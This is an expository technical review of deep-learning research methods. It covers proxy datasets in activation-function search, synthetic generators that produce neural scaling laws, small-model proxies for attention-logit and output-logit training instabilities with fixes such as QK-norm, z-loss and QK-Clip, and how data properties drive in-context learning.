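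*Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for activation functions using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. For each proposed function, the evaluator trained small networks on generated data such as polynomials, periodic functions and physics formulas. It then scored them on inputs outside the training range, such as values from 0.5 to 1 after training on values from 0 to 0.5. The team hoped this would favor functions that generalize well.

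They then trained standard networks with the winning functions on real data. GELU in this table is a common smooth alternative to ReLU, and the first four rows are new functions:

| Activation function | Test loss on generated data (× 10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 88.6% | 61.0% |
| GMTU | 51.9 | 91.5% | 67.6% |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 94.6% | 74.5% |
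| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| GELU | 78.8 | 94.8% | 74.5% |
| ReLU | 93.1 | 94.7% | 73.5% |

The two best functions on the generated data are the two worst on ImageNet. Of the 14 pairs that differ on ImageNet, the better function also scores higher on the generated data in only 4, a decision accuracy of 29%. Six functions are a small sample, and four of them are in the table because they did well on the generated data. ImageNet also doesn't test generalization beyond the training range, the aim of the search. CLRS-30, a set of algorithm-learning tasks, does test it, but the result was similar for the turbulent function, which scored 0.833 against ReLU's 0.862.

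### Why searching is riskier than comparing

Some loss of advantage is normal whenever a researcher picks the best of many candidates. Suppose a candidate's lead on the proxy is *s* = *t* + *e*, where *t* is the part that carries over to the target and *e* is specific to the proxy. If the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected real advantage of a candidate with lead *s* is

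$$E[t \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where the σ² terms are the variances of *t* and *e*. If these are equal, only half of the lead is real. The winner is still the best bet, though, so this can't explain a function that ends up 12.5 points *behind* ReLU.

AlphaEvolve's search went wrong only after it had found useful functions. It first rediscovered known ones such as Swish, then found simple combinations such as GELUSine, which is GELU(*x*) + 0.1 sin *x*. Vitvitskyi and colleagues judge these combinations to be the best compromise between score and transfer. Later functions used statistics from a whole batch of examples, and they scored extremely well on the generated data because they exploited its peculiarities. One of them reached 22.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, where random guessing would do as well. In the formula's terms, *t* and *e* were no longer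 independent, because the changes that raised the later functions' proxy scores also made them less useful elsewhere.

A search can still work. GELU-Sinc beat ReLU on all four real datasets tested, if only slightly on the image tasks. *Learn, Freeze, and Transfer an Activation Function Across Architectures* (2026) recounts that Swish came from an automated search on a small network and transferred to larger models. But a dataset that reliably separates a convolutional network from a fully connected one may be unreliable for a search that tries thousands of candidates to raise the score. Anyone running such a search should also test candidates on a second, different dataset as it proceeds, and stop when gains on the first no longer carry over.

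### A checklist for any generator

1. Give each source of difficulty its own setting. In MNIST-1D, a researcher can change the translation without touching the noise, and so test whether a model's advantage really comes from handling shifted digits. The number of training examples should be adjustable too. Greydanus found that pooling, which merges neighboring values inside a network, helps when data is scarce but makes little difference when it is plentiful. A single dataset size would have shown only half of that.

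2. Leave room above and below the baselines. If a task is so easy that every model scores near the top, there is a *ceiling effect*, and if it is so hard that they all score near chance, there is a *floor effect*. Either one hides real differences. On MNIST-1D, chance is 10%, the linear model scores 32% and the best network 94%. The gaps also have to exceed the measurement error. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error is about 1.5 points for a model at 68% accuracy, so the 26-point gap to the convolutional network is safe but a 1-point gap means little.

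3. Build a control that removes the structure of interest and leaves everything else alone. For position, this is shuffling. The control should include at least one model that doesn't use the structure, and its score shouldn't change.

4. Generate fresh test data for the final comparison. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured what happens when researchers don't. They trained 36,000 models on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and three language tasks, and each time picked the best of 30 random hyperparameter settings, either on the test set or on separate validation data. Using the test set inflated accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D and by 0.1 to 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

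When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the ranking of the eight architectures stayed the same on both MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10. On two of the language tasks, some models swapped places, but only with their neighbors in the ranking. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that rankings survive this tuning, because those architectures were too far apart for it to reorder them. When only one model was tuned on the test set, however, three of the eight MNIST-1D networks could overtake a rival. The researchers used random search, and they warn that methods that learn from earlier results could inflate scores more.

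A generator makes it easy to avoid scoring a model on the same examples used to tune it. MNIST-1D uses the random seed 42 by default, so everyone who keeps the default gets the same 1,000 test examples. A researcher can tune on those, then keep the ten templates, change the seed and generate 100,000 new examples for the final score. The larger test set also cuts the standard error by a factor of ten.

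## Giving the data a structure that produces power laws

MNIST-1D can rank designs at a single size. To learn which design gains more from extra data or parameters, a researcher needs a dataset on which loss falls gradually over several orders of magnitude of either, as it does on real text. On most synthetic tasks, a network stays near chance until it has enough data, then solves the task almost completely within a narrow range of dataset sizes, so there is no power-law exponent to measure.

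There are several ways to build a power law into generated data, including combining many subtasks of very unequal frequency and nesting rules inside rules. These methods can produce identical curves, so matching the curve for real text is weak evidence about why real text produces a power law.

### Why a single task has no scaling law

In *sparse parity*, each input is a string of random bits, and the label depends on a few fixed positions that the network has to discover. The label is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, if the positions are 1, 4 and 6, the string 10110010 has label 0 because those positions hold 1, 1 and 0.

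A network that has found positions 1 and 4 but not 6 does no better than guessing, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time. Its loss stays near the coin-flip value of ln 2 (about 0.69) until it finds all three positions. Then the loss drops to almost zero and there is nothing left to learn. To produce a power law, the data must contain many things to learn, each of which lowers the loss by less than the one before.

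### Many subtasks of unequal frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn in discrete pieces called *quanta*. A piece might be a single fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list. The paper assumes that a network either has a piece or lacks it, that networks learn the most frequently useful pieces first, and that these frequencies follow a power law.

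Their toy dataset, *multitask sparse parity*, has these properties by construction. It contains 500 parity problems, each with its own three positions among the same 100 bits. The generator switches on one of 500 extra bits to indicate which problem applies, and it picks problem *k* with probability

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(a+1)}}{\zeta(a+1)}$$

where *a* is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The constant ζ(*a*+1) makes the probabilities of an unlimited list of problems add up to 1.

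Suppose that learning a subtask lowers the loss by Δ on the examples that need it. A network that has learned the *n* most frequent subtasks still pays Δ on all the others, so its excess loss (the part above the irreducible error) is

$$L_n - L_\infty = \Delta \sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{\Delta}{\zeta(a+1)} \int_n^\infty k^{-(a+1)}\,dk = \frac{\Delta}{a\,\zeta(a+1)}\, n^{-a}$$

If every subtask takes up the same number of parameters, then *n* is proportional to *N*, and the excess loss falls as *N*^(−*a*).

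To derive how loss scales with data, suppose the network needs τ examples of a subtask to learn it. A training set of *D* examples contains about *D p*ₖ examples of subtask *k*, so the rarest subtask the network can learn is subtask *n*, where *D p*ₙ = τ. Since *p*ₙ is proportional to *n*^(−(*a*+1)), *n* grows as *D*^(1/(*a*+1)), and the excess loss falls as *D*^(−*a*/(*a*+1)).

With *a* = 0.5, the exponents are 1/2 for parameters and 1/3 for data. Halving the excess loss takes four times the parameters or eight times the data. The table shows how this works out if each subtask needs 1,000 examples and learning it lowers its loss from ln 2 to zero:

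| Subtask | Share of examples | Training examples needed | Excess loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 38% | 2,600 | 0.428 |
| 10th | 1.2% | 83,000 | 0.164 |
| 100th | 0.038% | 2.6 million | 0.053 |
| 1,000th | 0.0012% | 83 million | 0.017 |

Every subtask still has an abrupt learning curve. But learning the 100th subtask lowers the average loss by only about 0.0003, or half a percent of the remaining excess loss. Hundreds of such steps look like a smooth line on a plot.

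Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, on 10,000 to 5 million examples, with *a* = 0.4. The average loss roughly followed the predicted power laws, while the loss on individual subtasks dropped suddenly, approximately in order from most to least frequent. The curve for parameters was noisier than the one for data, possibly because the random starting weights affect which subtasks a network learns.

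The derivation assumes an infinite list of subtasks. With 500 subtasks and *a* = 0.4, a network that has learned 100 of them has only about half the excess loss that the formula gives, and its loss falls about twice as steeply. An exponent fitted in this range would be much too high, so anyone reusing this dataset needs to generate far more subtasks than the largest network can learn.

### Rules nested inside rules

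The parity problems are independent of one another, whereas sentences contain phrases, which contain words. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) isolated this nested structure in the *Random Hierarchy Model*, a generator that expands a class label into an input one level at a time. For example, class X might become the pair "p q" or the pair "r p". Then p might become "1 2" or "3 3", and q might become "2 1" or "1 3". One input of class X is therefore "3 3 2 1". The pairs "1 2" and "3 3" are synonyms, since both stand for p.

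The generator draws the rules at random once and then keeps them fixed. Its difficulty parameters are the number of classes *c*, the number of symbols *v* at each level, the number of symbols *s* that replace each symbol, the number of synonyms *m*, and the number of levels *L*. An input has *s*^*L* tokens. No group of tokens can stand for two different symbols, so applying the rules in reverse leads from each input to a single class.

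Deep networks needed about

$$D^* = c\,m^L$$

training examples to bring their error below a tenth of the error of random guessing. With 8 classes, 8 symbols, 8 synonyms, pairs (*s* = 2) and three levels, *D*\* is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. This is a tiny fraction of the 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible inputs. A fourth level raises *D*\* only to 32,768 but the number of possible inputs to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Networks with just two layers needed a number of examples proportional to all possible inputs, which soon becomes impossible.

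The formula comes from comparing differences in frequency between classes with counting noise. Because the rules are random, a given pair of tokens is somewhat more common in some classes than in others, and synonyms share the same pattern of frequencies. A network can therefore group synonyms by counting, then treat each group as one symbol. A class has about *m*^*L* sequences of choices leading to a given position, spread over *mv* possible pairs, so the relative differences in frequency are about (*m*^*L*/(*mv*))^(−1/2). About *D*/(*cmv*) training examples belong to a given class and have a given pair in that position, so the relative counting noise is about (*D*/(*cmv*))^(−1/2). The differences and the noise are equal when *D* = *c m*^*L*.

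As a control, the team built a version with the same hierarchy but no such differences in frequency. Deep networks stayed close to chance on it even after training on over 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when there were more than two symbols. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, this version is a parity problem. A hierarchy alone therefore doesn't make a task learnable, because the lower levels also have to correlate with the answer.

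The team also used the formula to estimate that CIFAR-10 needs between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms instead of measuring them, and the range of synonyms alone changes the estimate by a factor of 27.

Classification error in this model still follows an S-shaped curve rather than a power law, because all the rules become learnable at about the same amount of data. Researchers have since found two ways to spread learning over a wider range of data amounts.

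In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) trained networks to predict the last token of an input from the others. The last token is strongly correlated with nearby tokens and only weakly with distant ones, so a small training set reveals only the short-range correlations. A network needs about *v m*^(2ℓ−1) examples to use the tree up to level ℓ. With *v* = 32 symbols, *m* = 8 synonyms per symbol and rules that produce pairs of symbols, that is roughly 256 examples for the first level, 16,000 for the second and 1 million for the third.

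Each level also narrows what the last token can be. By Cagnetta and Wyart's formula, the number of candidates falls on average from 32 to 8.7, then 3.1, then 1.7, approaching a limit of about 1.3. The distance from the limit shrinks about fourfold per level, and each level needs 64 times as much data as the one before. Since 4 is the cube root of 64, the excess loss eventually falls as *D*^(−1/3). In general, the exponent is ln(*v*^(*s*−1)/*m*) / (2 ln *m*). With only a few levels, the loss curve has visible steps around this trend.

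*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) combines the hierarchy with the power-law frequencies of the quantization model. At one level of the hierarchy, the *k*-th rule for each symbol has probability proportional to *k*^(−(1+*a*)). This turns the S-shaped classification curve into a power law with exponent *a*/(1+*a*), the same as in the quantization model. The power law begins only after a long initial phase of about *v m*^(*L*−1) examples, a length that depends on the hierarchy.

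In next-token prediction, the same change did not affect the exponent. It altered the details of the curve and the irreducible error, but transformers trained with rule frequencies ranging from uniform to extremely unequal all approached the slope set by the hierarchy. Therefore, even in data a researcher designed, power-law frequencies do not necessarily control the exponent.

These generators are much more regular than natural language, where phrases vary in length and the same sequence of words can have different structures. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) relaxed one restriction by introducing a family of grammars with adjustable ambiguity. They found that correlations at larger scales help deep networks resolve local ambiguities.

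### Random walks with no power law in the data

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports power laws from data with neither unequal subtasks nor a hierarchy. The data are random walks on a graph of 8,192 nodes connected at random by 53,292 edges, giving each node about 13 neighbors on average. Each step of a walk goes to a randomly chosen neighbor, and a two-layer transformer predicts the next node. The data contain no power law, because all nodes have a similar number of neighbors and correlations along the walk decay exponentially.

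The excess loss nevertheless fell roughly as *N*^(−1.03) and *D*^(−0.75). Exponential curves fitted worse than these power laws, with squared error about 7 times larger for parameters and 24 times larger for data. A graph with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68. Each run used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations, which is very little compute for a scaling experiment.

Ordinary statistics explains part of the scaling with data. A program that counts how often each node follows another estimates each probability with an error of about *D*^(−1/2). Excess loss depends on the square of that error, so it falls as 1/*D*. The transformer's excess loss fell more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75 that the study doesn't derive.

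Barkeshli and colleagues then moved toward real language in steps. They generated text from a table of bigram frequencies and from small transformers trained on web text, and trained two-layer transformers on each dataset:

| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a bigram table | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
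| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The exponent for parameters falls as the text becomes more realistic. The exponent for data hardly changes between the bigram table and real text, although the table only captures relationships between adjacent tokens. Text from a four-layer transformer gave nearly the same results as text from a two-layer one, perhaps because the model trained on them had only two layers and couldn't learn the differences. A small proxy model can therefore give similar results on datasets where a larger model's results would differ.

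### The same curve from different causes

Multitask sparse parity with *a* = 0.5 and next-token prediction in the Random Hierarchy Model with 32 symbols and 8 synonyms both have a data exponent of 1/3, so the exponent alone isn't enough to tell which generator produced the data. More data lets the network learn rarer subtasks in multitask sparse parity and use more distant tokens in the Random Hierarchy Model.

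The same applies to real text. If two explanations both predict a power law, observing a power law doesn't favor either. Matching the exponent adds little evidence when the explanation has a free parameter. For example, a researcher can make the quantization model produce any data exponent between 0 and 1 by choosing *a*.

*A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (Liu and Tegmark, 2023) shows how easily a matching power law can arise from another cause. Liu and Tegmark trained networks with one hidden layer to compute *y* = *x*², which has no subtasks or hierarchy. With a smooth activation function, the loss fell as one over the network's width. For ReLU networks, an earlier theory based on how finely a network can approximate a curve predicts that the loss falls as one over the fourth power of width, but this held only for the narrower networks. Liu and Tegmark proposed that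 a wide network contains many small subnetworks that each solve the problem, and that averaging their outputs cancels part of their errors.

Liu and Tegmark then extended the idea, which came from fitting a parabola, to language models. If depth grows in proportion to width, width grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, which gives an exponent of 1/3. This is within 0.01 of the 0.34 in the original Chinchilla fit. They say the match might be pure coincidence, and they have since added a note that their theory is questionable although the measurements stand. A close match to a published exponent therefore doesn't show that a theory is reliable.

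The measured exponents also depend on the training setup and on which parameters are counted. With a standard setup on real web text, Barkeshli and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.35 for parameters. They measured about 0.5 with a different rule for scaling the initial weights and learning rates, shorter inputs and smaller batches. When they counted the parameters in the table that converts tokens into numbers, their two-layer models reproduced the Chinchilla rule that parameters and data should grow about equally. When they left the table out of the count, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.74, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020.

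### Predictions that separate the explanations

In the quantization model, if the exponent for parameters is *a*, the exponent for data must be *a*/(1+*a*), which is always smaller. The refitted Chinchilla law has a parameter exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted data exponent is 0.366. The model does better on Barkeshli and colleagues' bigram text, the dataset most like a long list of separate facts of unequal frequency. It predicts 0.49 there, and they measured 0.55. It predicts 0.51 for the random graph and about 0.33 for real web text, but the measured values are 0.75 and 0.5.

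*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. In its alternative, the Domino model, the time needed to learn the first *n* skills is proportional to *n*. This makes the two exponents equal, which fits published results better. This error is therefore evidence against the quantization model's assumption about how long rare skills take to learn, but not necessarily against the idea of discrete skills.

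If that idea is right, the loss on an individual token should fall in sudden steps as models grow. Michaud and colleagues looked for such steps in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. They found that the loss dropped sharply once on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. They suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta at once, and concede that it may be simpler to assume learning is smooth. Some of the sharp drops might also be noise, because there was only one model of each size.

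"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to measure the frequencies of the quanta. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped tokens whose loss would respond to similar changes in the weights. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing number sequences. The loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so group size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

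This agreement is weak evidence, because a slope between −1.04 and −1.44 is compatible with any parameter exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both 0.083 and the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.348. The 0.083 is also doubtful, because Michaud and colleagues fitted it without a term for irreducible error. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia results with that term, the exponent nearly doubled.

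The explanation based on distant correlations has passed stricter tests. It implies that a model limited to a short context should stop improving once it has enough data to use all of that context. Cagnetta and Wyart derived this from the synthetic Random Hierarchy Model, then confirmed it in small language models trained on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles. They could use the correlations between tokens in the text to estimate where the loss would level off.

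Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted the data exponent from measurements of the text. Suppose the correlation between tokens *t* positions apart falls as *t*^(−κ). In a sample of *D* tokens, the noise in a measured correlation is about *D*^(−1/2), so the greatest distance at which a model can detect correlations is

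$$t^* \propto D^{1/(2\kappa)}$$

Suppose also that the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous *t* tokens, approaches its limit as *t*^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within distance *t*\*, then substituting *t*\* for *t* gives

$$L(D) - L_\infty \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\kappa)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141. Both predictions matched, within the margins of error, how the loss of transformers fell as they were trained on more of each dataset.

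The theory also predicts that multiplying each loss by *t*^γ and dividing the amount of data by *t*^(2κ) will make the learning curves for different context lengths coincide, and they approximately did. The quantization model makes no prediction about distance, so it would need a further assumption to explain this. The two ideas are still compatible, since a model might learn to use longer contexts through many discrete skills.

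This is much stronger evidence than a matching slope, because the team did not adjust γ or κ to fit the learning curves. But the measurements aren't completely independent of the models. Long contexts are too numerous to count directly, so the team estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. Several architectures gave consistent values, as did a method based on counting phrases. For one LLaMA-style model, the curves lined up better with κ between 0.6 and 0.7 than with the measured 0.88.

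The exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 are also far below the 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla law, possibly because the team fitted γ to the loss itself, without subtracting an irreducible part. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this omission can cut a fitted exponent by more than half.

Even with the largest training sets tested, the models could use correlations across only a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences. On WikiText, correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the measured κ applies only below that distance. Large language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, where a different process may limit the loss. The theory also addresses only how loss falls with the amount of data, not with the number of parameters.

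## Producing large-model behaviour in small models without adding size

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but some behaviours appear only at large size. For example, training can fail at settings that worked well for smaller models. To study such a behaviour with less compute, researchers look for a quantity that grows with model size and causes the behaviour, then raise that quantity directly in a small model.

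If the behavior has the same cause in both models, a cure that works in the small model should also work in the large one. The cure has to be specific to that cause, because a general one is weak evidence of what went wrong. Lowering the learning rate, for example, stops most kinds of training failure. The two models should also share an *internal signature*, a measurable change inside the network that comes with the behavior.

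Researchers have used small models in this way to study failed training runs, in-context learning and delayed generalization. The evidence that the behaviour has the same cause in small and large models is strongest for failed training runs and weakest for delayed generalization.

### Attention logits that grow too large

Dehghani and colleagues ran into one such failure while training an image model with 22 billion parameters. The trouble was in the attention layers. For each token *i*, an attention layer computes a query $q_i$ and compares it with the key $k_j$ of each token *j* that it can attend to:

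$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of values in a query or key. The scores $z_{ij}$ are the *attention logits*, and the softmax function converts them into weights that add up to 1. Logits of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If both logits are ten times larger, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the token attends almost entirely to its best match. Queries and keys each need to become only 3.2 times longer for the logits to grow tenfold.

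In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers fail at high learning rates in the same way as large ones. They trained models of many sizes on web text for 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens. Larger models diverged (their loss rose instead of falling) at lower learning rates, so raising a small model's learning rate has a similar effect to adding parameters. In both cases the attention logits grew because the queries and keys got longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. The failure also occurred in a variant of attention without softmax, so softmax was not the cause.

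Dehghani and colleagues' fix was *qk-layernorm*, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before comparing them. If that length is √*d*ₕ, no logit can exceed √*d*ₕ, which is 8 for a typical *d*ₕ of 64. In practice the layer also learns a scaling factor, so the limit can change. The fix worked equally well in the small models. It also let Wortsman and colleagues train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, hundreds of times higher than usual for that size.

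This is good evidence that the divergence has the same cause in small and large models. In both, the largest attention logit grows before the loss diverges, and the fix acts on that logit.

### Output logits that drift downward

The second failure occurs at the other end of the network. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from logits $y_i$, one for each token in its vocabulary:

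$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$$

Subtracting 100 from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the logits from drifting up or down together. In some large runs they became extremely negative and training broke down. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this failure in a transformer with 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. This failure came toward the end of training, unlike the attention failure.

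The fix, *z-loss*, adds $10^{-4} \log^2 Z$ to the loss. When log *Z* is −10, the penalty is only 0.01, but at −100 it is 1.0, which is large for a language model. Z-loss prevented the instability at every size. Without it, models of every size were unstable when trained with no *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Weight decay alone stabilized the larger models tested, so researchers can study this failure in a small model by turning weight decay off.

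### Measuring how fragile training is

Whether a run diverges at one learning rate is a crude measure, so Wortsman and colleagues trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and computed its *learning-rate sensitivity*:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{average over } \eta \text{ of } \left[\min(\ell(\eta), \ell_0) - \ell^*\right]$$

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ\* is the best of the seven losses, and ℓ₀ is the loss before training. The cap at ℓ₀ prevents a single diverged run from dominating the average.

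Suppose a model's loss is 10.4 before training and 3.0 at best. Five learning rates give losses of 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, and training diverges at the two highest rates, so those two runs count as 10.4. The sensitivity is then (0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 + 7.4 + 7.4) / 7 = 2.17. If a fix brings the last two losses down to 3.2 and 3.4, the sensitivity falls to 0.14, although the best loss hasn't changed.

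Qk-layernorm lowered sensitivity at every size, but sensitivity still rose as the models grew, and faster with added depth than with added width. Increasing the learning rate gradually at the start of training also lowered sensitivity, particularly in the larger models. However, the measure may be less useful to a developer who already knows the best learning rate for the target and doesn't need to know what happens at one a hundred times higher.

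### Predicting a failure before it happens

Wortsman and colleagues then tried to predict a divergence. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 steps, 2% of the full run, and for each learning rate fitted a curve relating it to model size. Every run in which this logit exceeded 10,000 had diverged. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that the logit would exceed 10,000 at the next model size. They trained a model of that size, with 4.8 billion parameters and no qk-layernorm, and it diverged. The curve's prediction was also close to the logit's actual value.

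This is a single forecast, and the threshold came from runs that had already failed. To test whether they could have found the threshold with less compute, the team forced the attention logits in a 10-million-parameter network to chosen sizes. Its loss worsened when the largest logit reached around 1,000. At 10,000, the network did worse than a version with no attention or other hidden layers.

The same approach revealed a less familiar problem with AdamW, the standard training algorithm. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and in a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3 they fell to about 10⁻⁸, so the constant cut each update roughly in half. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶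 made training diverge.

These results cover slow divergence. Large training runs also have sudden loss spikes, from which the loss often recovers. Other researchers attribute these spikes to the curvature of the loss surface, so a spike in a small model at a high learning rate does not by itself show that attention logits caused it.

### How developers use the cures now

Both fixes are common in recent models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 language models, cites Wortsman and colleagues for its z-loss, which has the same coefficient of 10⁻⁴. OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 normalize queries and keys (now called QK-norm, and often done with a simpler formula), according to *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026). Even *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), a Spanish cybersecurity model with 42 million parameters, uses both.

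Kimi K2, a model with about 1 trillion parameters, needed a different fix. Its attention layers store keys in compressed form and never fully reconstruct them when generating text, so ordinary QK-norm can't be used. The developers also used Muon, a newer training algorithm that makes logits explode more often than AdamW does. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the largest attention logit soon passed 1,000 in a trial run with 53 billion parameters, and that such values usually lead to instability. Wortsman and colleagues' 10-million-parameter network had begun to have trouble at about the same value.

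The developers' solution, *QK-Clip*, shrinks the query and key weights whenever a logit exceeds 100. If the largest logit is 400, it multiplies both sets of weights by √(100/400), or one half. Kimi K2's logits stayed at the limit early in training, then fell without further clipping after about 30% of the run, and the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The evidence that the clip was necessary comes from the smaller runs, because nobody trained a second Kimi K2 without it.

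*Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model that uses QK-Clip, with a limit of 100 that rises to 200 for long inputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a form of compressed attention that allows direct normalization, so its developers did not use QK-Clip. Where both methods are possible, normalization seems the better choice. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), it gave a lower training loss than clipping throughout the training of a 400-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) found that clipping could not prevent instability at a learning rate of 0.03. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), training with z-loss still occasionally diverged at high learning rates, while training with two alternatives did not.

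QK-norm helps mainly when the learning rate is high enough to disrupt training. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) includes a test on a 360-million-parameter model. At a learning rate of 0.001, the final loss was 2.496 with QK-norm and 6.334 without it. At 0.00003, the model without it did slightly better.

QK-norm also has a drawback, because it removes most of the information carried by the length of a key. When Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between tokens, the loss rose by 0.188 in a standard 190-million-parameter model but by only 0.0001 with QK-norm, since that model had almost no length information to lose. At 7 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.89 with standard attention, 2.90 with QK-norm, and 2.86 with an alternative that limits the logits but keeps the length information.

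*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) shows how testing fixes can help locate the cause of a failure. The study took two training runs that collapse in low-precision arithmetic and applied each fix at the same step. Clipping on the query-key side rescued both runs, which ended with losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Adjusting the softmax left them at 6.45 and 8.07. Capping the softmax scores worked only when it also weakened the gradients flowing back to the queries and keys, so both successful fixes involve the query-key side.

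### In-context learning from the right data

In-context learning first attracted wide attention in large language models such as GPT-3, which nobody had explicitly trained to do it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues suspected that the ability came partly from the statistics of text (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). Words are *bursty*, meaning that a rare name, for example, may be absent from thousands of documents and then appear ten times in one. They therefore trained a small model on data with this property instead of enlarging the model.

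The training data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each input contained eight images, each followed by its label, and a ninth image for the model to label. In bursty inputs, the ninth image's character appeared three times among the first eight. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't just repeat the most common label. Each character kept the same label throughout training. The model, a transformer with 12 layers and a width of 64, could therefore memorize the labels in its weights or look them up in the input.

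Two tests showed whether the model had learned in context or memorized labels. To test in-context learning, the researchers showed it two characters it had never seen, randomly labeled 0 and 1, with four examples of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. To test memorization, they asked for the label of a familiar character that did not appear earlier in the input, where guessing would usually be right 1 time in 1,600.

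The more bursty inputs the training data contained, the better the model learned in context and the less it memorized. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did rotating and flipping the images to reach 12,800. Varying the drawings of each character, which makes memorization harder, also had this effect. Recurrent networks of equal size never performed above chance at in-context learning. But that result covers only two older designs, and Bick and colleagues later found in-context retrieval in large recurrent models of a newer kind.

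Large language models can both memorize common facts and learn new ones from the input. Chan and colleagues got both abilities from a small model by making some characters much more common than others. They gave the character of rank *x* a probability proportional to 1/*x*^α. When α is 0, all 12,800 characters are equally common, and the model learned only in context. When α is 1, the ten most common characters make up about 29% of the data. The model memorized those ten and still learned in context, presumably because thousands of other characters were too rare to memorize. With a stronger skew, in-context learning declined. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, though the best exponent for a small model may depend on the training setup.

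### What the small model does internally

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced most of these effects in a much simpler network, with two attention layers followed by a small classifier. Random vectors replaced the images. Each input had eight labeled items, and there were 32 possible labels.

The network first learned to guess one of the labels in the input, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to at most 1/8. After a long plateau, it suddenly learned to pick the right one, just as an *induction head*, a two-step circuit for looking things up, appeared. In the first layer, each label attends to the item just before it and copies that item's content. In the second, the final item attends to a label carrying matching content and copies that label. Reddy replaced the attention layers with a model of this circuit that had only two adjustable numbers,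 and it reproduced the effects of all the data properties.

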